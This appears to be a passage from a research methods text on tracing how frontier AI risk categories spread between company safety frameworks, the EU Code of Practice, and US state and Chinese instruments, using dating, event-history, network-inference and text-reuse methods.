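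Mixing two kinds of date causes similar errors. The EU Code of Practice and a guide to AI emergencies from China's TC260 both cover responses to serious incidents. The Code's first draft came out in November 2024 and its final text in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, TC260 released a draft of its guide in December 2024 and the official version in September 2025. The Code comes first if we compare drafts or compare final texts, but second if we compare its final text with the Chinese draft. The order of bills also depends on which dates we use. New York's legislature passed RAISE before California enacted SB 53, but New York's current text is later than California's.

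Entry into force is the least useful date for tracing copying, because drafters elsewhere can read a law before it takes effect. SB 53, for example, became law in September 2025 but took effect on 1 January 2026.

One instrument can also have several adoption dates. Pistillo counts 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments at the summit in May 2024, while Zhang and colleagues count 20 signatories. The others joined later, so a researcher who gave all 20 the summit's date would date the later ones too early.

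The date at the top of a web page may not apply to text added later. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in a post dated 22 September 2025. The post now also has a paragraph on version 3.1, which introduced "tracked capability levels" on 17 April 2026. Software that used the post's date for all of its text would date those levels almost seven months too early.

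When a page has no reliable date, its contents can help narrow down when it was last updated. The online edition of METR's comparison of company policies lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, so METR must have updated the comparison on or after 22 September 2025. It also lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). METR probably made the update before then, but this is less certain because its staff may not have noticed the change at once.

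### When four risk categories first appeared

The next table gives the date each category first appeared in a company's published framework or in an international text. For Google DeepMind, the version dates come from *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the first categories from AGORA's summary of version 1.0 (Google DeepMind, 2024), and the later addition of harmful manipulation from Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

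| Source | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | September 2023 | September 2023, as "autonomy and replication" | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023, biotechnology only | November 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023, disinformation only |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023, as "model autonomy" | December 2023, as "persuasion" |
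| Google DeepMind | May 2024, biosecurity only | May 2024 | May 2024, as "autonomy" | September 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None | None | None | None |
| EU Code, first draft | November 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 |

Some of these dates depend on how the codebook defines each category. If disinformation counts as harmful manipulation, the governments at Bletchley named the category six weeks before OpenAI did; otherwise, OpenAI named it first.

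The Seoul row is empty because the signatories promised to assess severe risks and set thresholds for them, but each company could choose which risks. A count of categories would therefore give the commitments no role. But the signatories also agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) released version 2.0 of its framework six days before the summit began.

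A company may take an interest in a risk before adding it to its framework. When Axios asked about harmful manipulation in September 2025, a Google DeepMind representative said the company would "continue to track this capability", which suggests that it was already tracking it.

### The EU Code from first draft to final text

Independent experts drafted the EU Code for the European Commission after recital 110 of the AI Act gave a longer list of risks. Their first draft, of 14 November 2024, had six main categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, of 19 December, kept discrimination on the main list. In the third, of 11 March 2025, the drafters moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider and no longer listed automated AI research separately. The remaining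 four categories are also in the final text of 10 July 2025: CBRN, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation.

Automated AI research, one of the two categories that dropped out, could have come from several sources. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added a threshold for it one month before the Code's first draft. OpenAI had included AI research under model autonomy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had made machine learning research a separate domain in May 2024. All three frameworks were public in time for the drafters to use them, so the dates are not enough to identify a source.

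The requirement to have a framework may be a clearer example of spread from companies to the EU than any risk category. The second draft committed companies to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" setting out how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Pistillo describes the framework's contents as essentially the core elements of the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

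### Categories that companies added or removed

Companies removed or downgraded several risk categories in 2025 and 2026. A table of first appearances doesn't show these changes, so the next table covers later versions, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
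|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological thresholds only | No threshold | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | No threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; autonomous replication under research | Removed |
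| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Included | Included | Included | Included, but "exploratory" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Included | Included | Included, as misalignment | Included |

Anthropic named cyber threats in 2023, put them under "ongoing assessment" without a threshold in 2024, and has no cyber row in its current table of thresholds. Its change log does not explain these changes, because the entry for version 3.0 describes only a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a summary elsewhere. More broadly, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

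Anthropic deals with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so a timeline built from the Responsible Scaling Policy alone would be incomplete. The missing row therefore does not show that Anthropic stopped managing cyber risk.

OpenAI also has two documents, which treat manipulation differently. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet its criteria for severe harm. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework that explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. The second framework includes harmful manipulation. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it, so OpenAI almost certainly brought the category back because of the EU Code.

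The second framework also shows signs of borrowing from California's SB 53. OpenAI uses the law's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, though its own Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of deaths. It also repeats the law's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft, but places these crimes under loss of control, whereas SB 53 lists them separately from evading a developer's control.

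Google DeepMind's case is less clear. The company added harmful manipulation two months after the EU Code became final, so the Code could have prompted the change, but so could its earlier drafts, OpenAI's 2023 framework or the company's own research. The Code could also have influenced the company indirectly through *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an August document on METR's website that has the same four categories. The April 2026 update is easy to overlook because, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes, it was the only version without a press release.

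### Event-history analysis

Political scientists who study many adopters use statistics to look for diffusion in dates. *Event-history analysis* estimates how likely a body is to adopt a policy in each period if it has not already done so. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought the method into diffusion research in 1990 with a study of American state lotteries. The probability is called the *hazard*. If $T_i$ is the period in which body $i$ adopts, then

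$$h_{i,t} = P(T_i = t \mid T_i \geq t)$$

A common model makes the hazard depend on earlier adopters:

$$\log\frac{h_{i,t}}{1-h_{i,t}} = \alpha_t + \beta x_{i,t} + \gamma A_{i,t-1}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the general tendency to adopt in period $t$, and $x_{i,t}$ is a feature of the body, such as a company's size. $A_{i,t-1}$ is the number of earlier adopters the body might be following, such as neighbouring states or close rivals. If $\gamma$ is above zero, a body is more likely to adopt when more of them already have.

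Suppose $\alpha_t$ is −3, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and company size has no effect.

| Earlier adopters | Hazard in the next period |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 50% |

A rising adoption hazard does not prove diffusion, because anything else that grows over time can produce the same pattern. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to publish a safety framework, four days before the Seoul commitments. Nine more had published by the time METR listed twelve companies with frameworks. These nine had more examples to copy, but most had also promised to publish by the Paris summit.

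Letting $\alpha_t$ vary by period would absorb the effect of the deadline, but it would also absorb the effect of earlier adopters if every company could see the same ones. Estimating $\gamma$ then requires companies to differ in whom they follow, and a researcher would have to justify those differences with evidence other than the dates.

The number of adoptions is a further problem. Suppose half of the bodies are exposed to an earlier adopter at any time, and exposure doubles the hazard. With $d$ adoptions, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly $2/\sqrt{d}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

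$$d = \frac{4(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln 2)^2} \approx 65$$

adoptions. With twelve, the chance is about 22%, and with 30 it is still just under half. These figures assume that the researcher has measured exposure correctly and has no other causes to adjust for, so real studies would do worse.

### Comparing pairs of adopters

*Dyadic* event-history analysis takes each pair of a possible follower and a possible leader, and estimates the chance that the follower moves closer to the leader's policy in a given period. Researchers can use it to test whether bodies tend to follow rivals, neighbours or others with similar politics.

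In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its risk categories. This brought it closer to the EU Code but further from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which had dropped persuasion in April. A dataset that recorded only first adoptions would still count OpenAI as an adopter, so Google DeepMind would seem to have followed it.

Analyzing pairs also makes a small collection look larger than it is. Twelve companies form 132 ordered pairs, but a single company's decision can affect the 11 pairs in which it is the follower. Treating those 11 outcomes as independent would make the results look far more certain than data from twelve companies can support.

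### Inferring a network from repeated sequences

With event-history models, the researcher has to propose who might be following whom. *Network inference* instead estimates those ties from the order in which adopters take up many policies. Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, Jure Leskovec and Andreas Krause published one such algorithm, NetInf, in 2010 and used it to study how news spreads between websites.

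NetInf takes a set of *cascades*. In policy research, each cascade is one policy, with a list of its adopters and their dates. The algorithm assumes that each adopter after the first got the policy from one earlier adopter, and that short gaps are more likely than long ones. If the gap is $\Delta$, one choice is to make the likelihood of transmission proportional to

$$e^{-\Delta/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls. The algorithm finds the most likely tree of transmission for each cascade. It then builds up a network one tie at a time, always adding the tie that most improves the fit across all the cascades.

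Bruce Desmarais, Jeffrey Harden and Frederick Boehmke applied NetInf in 2015 to well over a hundred policies that American states had adopted across five decades. If one state repeatedly adopts policies soon after another, on largely unrelated subjects, a tie between the two can explain many cascades at once. Linder and colleagues found extra shared wording between states with such ties, which gives the inferred networks some outside support.

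The method depends on that repetition. If 12 bodies adopt one policy on 12 different dates, each body after the first could have followed any earlier one. That allows 11!, or 39,916,800, possible trees, and the only evidence for choosing among them is the length of the gaps between adoption dates.

With few policies, some bodies will look like leaders by chance alone. If 12 bodies adopt four policies in random order, the probability that one particular body comes before another all four times is 1/16, so about eight of the 132 ordered pairs would show a perfect record by luck. If 50 states adopt 100 policies in random order, the probability that one particular state comes before another at least 70 times is about 0.004%, so we would expect only about 0.1 such records among the 2,450 ordered pairs.

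The four frontier AI risk categories provide only two usable sequences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each introduced CBRN or biosecurity, cyberattack and autonomy together in a single document, so those three categories form one sequence. Harmful manipulation forms the second. Splitting CBRN into its four weapon types would add rows to the data but hardly any new information.

NetInf can also infer a direct link between two documents that only share a source. Anthropic published its policy three months before OpenAI's, so the algorithm might well infer a link from Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's. But both companies acknowledged the idea of responsible scaling policies, and OpenAI credits METR with introducing it. METR is not an AI developer, so it would probably be missing from a dataset of company frameworks.

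With so few documents, acknowledgements can reveal connections that adoption dates would miss. In footnotes to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. OpenAI used those criteria to justify removing persuasion as a risk category. Meta's framework may therefore have contributed to that removal, which a dataset of adoptions would not record.

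## What the traces can and cannot show about influence

By acknowledging Meta's framework, OpenAI showed that its staff had read it and made some use of it. But the acknowledgement does not show whether OpenAI would have kept persuasion as a risk category if Meta had published nothing. People use "influence" to mean either that a document was used or that it changed a decision, although the second claim needs much more evidence.

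### A ladder of claims

| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The texts match | Both texts and a stated rule for what counts as a match | SB 53 and Executive Order 14110 both name loss of control |
| One text descends from the other | Long or odd shared wording, dates that fit, and no other text that explains the match equally well | Recital 110 very probably descends from the G7 Code |
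| The drafters knew the source | A citation, an acknowledgement, a working draft or a first-hand account | SB 53 names the California Report |
| The source changed what they adopted | Good evidence of what they would have adopted without it | New York replaced a text it had already passed |
| The source changed what regulators or developers did | Records of conduct before and after, and grounds for ruling out other causes | See below |

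The claims get harder to prove further down the table, but a later one can be true even if an earlier one is false. SB 53's drafters knew the California Report, whether or not any of its wording went into the law. A drafter can also copy a sentence from a briefing without learning its original source.

Most text-reuse studies either show only that texts match or also argue that one came from another. Linder and colleagues presented their alignment scores as a measure of policy similarity. Wilkerson and colleagues argued that many provisions of the Affordable Care Act came from earlier bills. Memon and colleagues showed that drafters knew their source in the eight cases where one state acknowledged borrowing from another. Event-history studies try to show that earlier adopters changed what later ones adopted, but they usually don't check whether the later adopters copied any text.

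New York offers unusually good evidence that California's law changed a decision. Its legislature had already passed a bill with no separate item for cyberattack or loss of control, so we know roughly what the state might have enacted without California's law, though we don't know whether the governor would have signed it.

Changes in conduct are even harder to establish. A company can add a risk to its framework without running any new tests, or it may have tested for that risk long before adding it. OpenAI almost certainly put harmful manipulation into its second framework because of the EU Code. To show that the Code also changed OpenAI's conduct, a researcher would need dated test records or evidence that the company delayed a release.

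### Long passages and short lists

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same evidence is under two explanations:

$$R = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation 1})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation 2})}$$

The White House commitments and the G7 Code share 27 consecutive words. Suppose a drafter working independently has an even chance of matching each successive word. The chance of matching all 27 is then $0.5^{27}$, or about one in 134 million. If the drafter copied the other document, the chance that a passage this long survives editing might be 50%. If both drafters copied a third document, it might be 40%, because both would have to leave the passage unchanged.

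For comparison, suppose two documents share only a list of three risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Anyone who asked experts about catastrophic AI risk in 2025 would probably have heard all three, so two lists written independently might have a 40% chance of matching.

| Evidence | Chance if copied directly | Chance if from a common source | Chance if independent | Direct copying against independence | Direct copying against a common source |
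|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 identical words | 50% | 40% | 1 in 134 million | 67 million | 1.25 |
| The same three risks | 90% | 80% | 40% | 2.25 | 1.13 |

These percentages are invented, but other reasonable figures would give much the same first row. The long passage almost rules out independent drafting, but it hardly helps distinguish direct copying from a common source. A passage of 100 words would have the same limitation.

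The researcher's starting beliefs therefore still matter. Suppose that, before comparing the texts, a researcher gives direct copying a 10% chance, a common source 30% and independence 60%. The long passage changes these to 29%, 71% and almost zero. From the same starting point, the list of three risks changes them to 16%, 42% and 42%.

Drafters don't choose risks at random, and a study that assumed they did would find borrowing almost everywhere. If drafters picked three risks at random from ten, the chance of an independent match would be one in 120. The list would be much better evidence of copying, because the ratio of direct copying to independence would be 108 instead of 2.25.

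A researcher can distinguish direct copying from use of a common source only if the later text repeats a detail, such as an error, that appears in just one of the possible sources. Without such a detail, the best course is to search older texts for the passage and report that either explanation is possible.

### Shared problems and like-minded governments

Governments can also add the same risk because they are responding to the same event. If a new model proved very good at hacking, several might add cyberattack to their lists within a month without reading one another's drafts. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another tend to share outside conditions that affect their behavior.

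A second problem is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people or bodies to form ties. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. They may also have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same thrill-seeking may have made them both jump.

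In policy terms, let $X_i$ be a hidden trait of government $i$, such as how much its officials worry about AI. Let $A_{ij}$ record whether $i$ has ties to government $j$, and let $Y_i(t)$ record whether $i$ has adopted a risk category by time $t$. Then:

- $j$'s earlier adoption, $Y_j(t-1)$, is a clue to how worried $j$'s officials are, $X_j$;
- because worried governments form ties with one another, $X_j$ is a clue to $X_i$;
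- $X_i$ affects whether $i$ adopts, $Y_i(t)$.

Adoption by $j$ therefore predicts later adoption by $i$ even if $i$'s officials pay no attention to $j$. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data of this kind cannot separate the two explanations without strong assumptions. Controlling for measured traits solves the problem only if they capture everything in $X$ that affects adoption, or everything in $X$ that affects ties.

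Followers can resemble leaders more than leaders resemble followers even when there is no influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who each named one friend. Nobody influenced anybody, but people tended to name friends whose hidden trait was near the middle of the range. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend appeared to influence the person who named them more than the reverse. Without bias, the figure would have been about half. A few central states could look like leaders for a similar reason, even if they influenced no one.

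Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. In another simulation, people chose between two options by copying randomly chosen neighbours, most of whom were of their own social type. After 3,000 steps, one option was clearly associated with one type, although type had no effect on anyone's choice. If states led by Democrats mostly copy one another, a risk list that one of them happened to write first could look like a product of the party's values.

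Long shared passages partly answer these objections. Officials with the same worries may each decide to regulate loss of control, but they won't independently write the same 27 words. Homophily is therefore a weak objection to the claim that one text derives from another, but a much stronger one to the claim that the source changed the decision, because a like-minded government might have adopted the same category anyway, in its own words.

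Shalizi and Thomas describe a partial remedy from Elwert and Christakis's research on widowhood, which is to compare the apparent influence of $j$ with that of a third party who is as similar to $i$ as $j$ is but could not have influenced the outcome. If $j$'s apparent influence is larger, the difference is presumably real influence. For risk lists, the third party could be an equally worried government whose draft was still secret when $i$'s officials wrote theirs.

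### Meetings, drafts and lobbying

Officials also pick up ideas in conversations and from drafts that the public never sees. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) cites testimony that the US House of Representatives' drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. A corpus of introduced bills leaves out most of that drafting. The office may also be a common source, since two members who have never read each other's bills can get the same wording from its lawyers.

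Lobbyists may try to have text removed, which text-reuse software cannot detect. Governor Hochul's proposal to use California's wording in New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lapowsky reports that an industry group had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. In the week Lapowsky's report appeared, a political action committee whose funders include OpenAI's president launched an advertisement against the act's sponsor.

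The texts show what Governor Hochul proposed to copy but not why, and none of this proves that lobbying caused the change. One person who had seen the proposal thought the committee had "scared" Hochul, but her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. The act's sponsor had himself recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. New York's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, reportedly preferred some of the original act's language to California's.

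The lack of a textual trace is therefore weak evidence against influence, but it doesn't justify assuming hidden influence wherever texts differ. Researchers can report that they found no trace and list the meetings, drafts or records they couldn't check.

### Copying for compatibility

A legislature may copy a risk list because companies already comply with it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Legislators who want uniform rules can adopt the whole definition of catastrophic risk without having an opinion on each item.

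When a legislature copies a risk category from another state's law, that is diffusion, but it is not evidence that anyone was persuaded. Hearings are a better guide to whether legislators were persuaded. If they questioned witnesses about loss of control and debated whether to keep it in the bill, they probably had a view on it. If they discussed only the cost of having different rules in each state, compatibility is the more likely motive.

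### Drafting with language models

Two offices that have no contact could still get the same sentence if both ask a language model to define catastrophic AI risk. The likelihood ratios so far leave this out, because they are based on the assumption that drafters without contact choose their own words. The model would then be a common source that neither office thinks to cite. If its training data included SB 53, the sentence might even come from California's law without either office knowing it.

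Language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models and compared the answers using embeddings. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in product descriptions, and two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto.

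Those averages probably make the models look more alike than they are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline did not explain all the similarity. When 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of them compared it to a river.

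Neither study measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would have been. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett (2026) did compare models with people, and found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were more alike than people's. It is unclear how far this finding applies to legal definitions, where human drafters also follow narrow conventions.

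Even occasional use of models would weaken the evidence from a long match. Suppose that in one pair of offices in ten, both offices use a model to draft the passage, and that the models give both the same 27 words once in a thousand times. The chance of a match without contact is then about one in 10,000, and the ratio in favour of direct copying falls from 67 million to 5,000. That is still strong evidence, but a shared six-word phrase would be weaker evidence because a model could easily give it to both offices. Researchers can estimate the risk by giving several hundred drafting requests to models that were available at the time and counting how often the shared wording appears.

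Officials are using AI drafting tools. Stan reports that four congressional staff members told Politico that AI drafting was becoming routine in the House, and that one person who had advised the drafting office said its lawyers spent longer fixing such bills than writing them from scratch. The lawyers' corrections may remove some of the models' phrasing. The US Treasury has reported a tool that can draft regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). At the Department of Transportation, a presenter told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reports. State and federal lawmakers have also disclosed using AI to draft bills, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

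Two studies have tried to measure AI use from the text of documents. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained software to tell older parliamentary texts from versions written by language models, then ran it on newer written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from the Swedish parliament.

| Texts flagged as AI-written | Earliest period | Latest period |
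|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (January–April 2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (January–April 2026) |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The figures for the earliest periods are effectively false-positive rates, because those periods came before ChatGPT. A keyword search followed by manual checks found no text that disclosed AI use. The UK paragraph figure had already risen to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Changes in subject or style may therefore explain some of the later increase too.

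For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 3,068 American and Chinese documents. It flagged almost nothing from 2021. In early 2026, the average share of flagged text was 13% at China's internet regulator, 11% at its science ministry and 10% in a US Army journal. The detector found no sign of AI writing in AI-related Federal Register documents or in releases from the White House science office, though the science office's 2026 sample had only five documents. The regulator's sample mixed rules with news and commentary, so the 13% may not apply to its rules. Pangram helped fund the study, and its detector has had little independent testing on Chinese text.

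Detectors are least reliable on short texts, which seriously limits their use for studying risk lists. Suvanto and colleagues left paragraphs of fewer than 30 words unclassified, and TC260's phrase about non-experts has only 12 words. Paraphrasing can also defeat detectors. Even a correct result shows only that a model probably helped with a document, and a drafter could still have pasted in the risk list by hand.

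### Drafts, records and interviews

Evidence from the drafting process can settle questions that finished texts leave open. Redlines, or marked-up drafts, are especially useful because they show both the starting text and the drafter's changes. Two people told Lapowsky that Hochul's redlines capped fines at $1 million. The final law allows $3 million for repeat violations, so the penalties must have changed in later negotiations. Both people criticised the proposal, which is more reason to doubt their account of her motives than of the text.

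Committee reports, hearing transcripts and sponsors' statements can show when a risk entered the discussion and who raised it. Public records requests can turn up drafts and emails, but the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress and lets agencies withhold many internal drafts. The public can request the Biden White House's records from January 2030, five years after Biden left office, and these may show who wrote the July 2023 risk list. EU citizens and residents can already ask the European Commission for the earlier version of recital 110, though the Commission may refuse in order to protect its decision-making.

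Interviews can reveal meetings that left no record, but people forget, and some have reasons to exaggerate or deny a source's role. An interviewer should ask a drafter where the list of risk categories came from before showing the matching text, because a drafter who sees the match first may falsely remember a connection.

Political scientists combine such evidence through *process tracing*, which follows one decision step by step and tests rival explanations at each step. Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test in 1997. This is how they might apply to the claim that TC260's drafters took their sentence about non-experts from the American order:

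| Test | Example of evidence | If it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The drafters had access to the order's wording before they finished | The claim survives | The claim almost certainly fails |
| Smoking gun | A working draft quotes the order beside the sentence | The claim is almost certainly true | The claim is only slightly weaker |
| Straw in the wind | A committee member attended a talk on the order | The claim is slightly stronger | The claim is slightly weaker |
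| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting file identifies the sentence's source as the order | The claim is true and its rivals fail | If the file identifies another source, the claim fails |

These tests can be expressed as likelihood ratios. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a working draft would turn up if the claim were true, and a 0.1% chance if it were false. Finding the draft would multiply the odds of the claim by 200, but failing to find it would lower them by only about 20%, so researchers learn very little from searching a few archives without success.

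### A study of risk categories

Most American state legislatures convene in January 2027. Before then, a researcher could publish a plan for studying whether SB 53 changes which risks other states' bills name. The bills' final texts would not yet exist, so nobody could choose the claims to fit the results.

The plan should separately state the claims that later bills match SB 53's list, that their wording derives from it, and that the law changed which risks legislators chose. For each claim, it should define what counts as a match, the cut-offs, and the result that would count against the claim. To support the claim about wording, for example, a bill might need to contain wording that appears in SB 53 but in no earlier instrument. The researcher would also need to check whether that wording reached the bill through New York or Illinois.

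For the claim about legislators' choices, the researcher needs a comparison group. Harmful manipulation and large-scale discrimination would work fairly well, because drafts of the EU Code named both and SB 53's list has neither. If concern about AI is simply growing, all these categories should become more common. If SB 53 is making a difference, its own categories should grow more:

$$D = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{SB 53 risks}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison risks}}$$

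Suppose SB 53's risks go from appearing in an average of 30% of bills to 70%, while the comparison risks go from 20% to 30%. $D$ is then 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points. A widely reported incident in which an AI system escaped control could produce the same result, so the researcher should state in the plan, in advance, how to handle such events. States introduce only a handful of frontier AI bills each session, according to MultiState, so the study would need data from several sessions to detect anything but a large effect.

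The text comparison also needs a comparison group. Compared with random pairs of laws, almost any two risk lists would look suspiciously similar. A fairer group would be risk definitions whose drafters could not have seen one another's work, plus several hundred that language models wrote on request.

Two people should read every match above a low cut-off, without knowing the state or date, and a random sample of pairs below it. This can change the results a great deal. When Das and Guha looked for AI systems that appeared in two different registers, their software found 490 possible pairs, of which they confirmed only 81 by hand.

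The statistical test should account for each bill appearing in many pairs. Das and Guha shuffled the adoption dates among whole registers and recalculated the result each time. Registers that began within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the rest. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time.

In the final stage, the researcher should seek drafts and interview sponsors for all the matching bills and a similar number of non-matching ones. A sponsor may have read SB 53 and rejected part of its list, and no text comparison would find that kind of influence.

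The plan should make no claim about developers' conduct. The largest developers already have to follow California's law, so another state could copy that law's risk list word for word without changing what those developers do.
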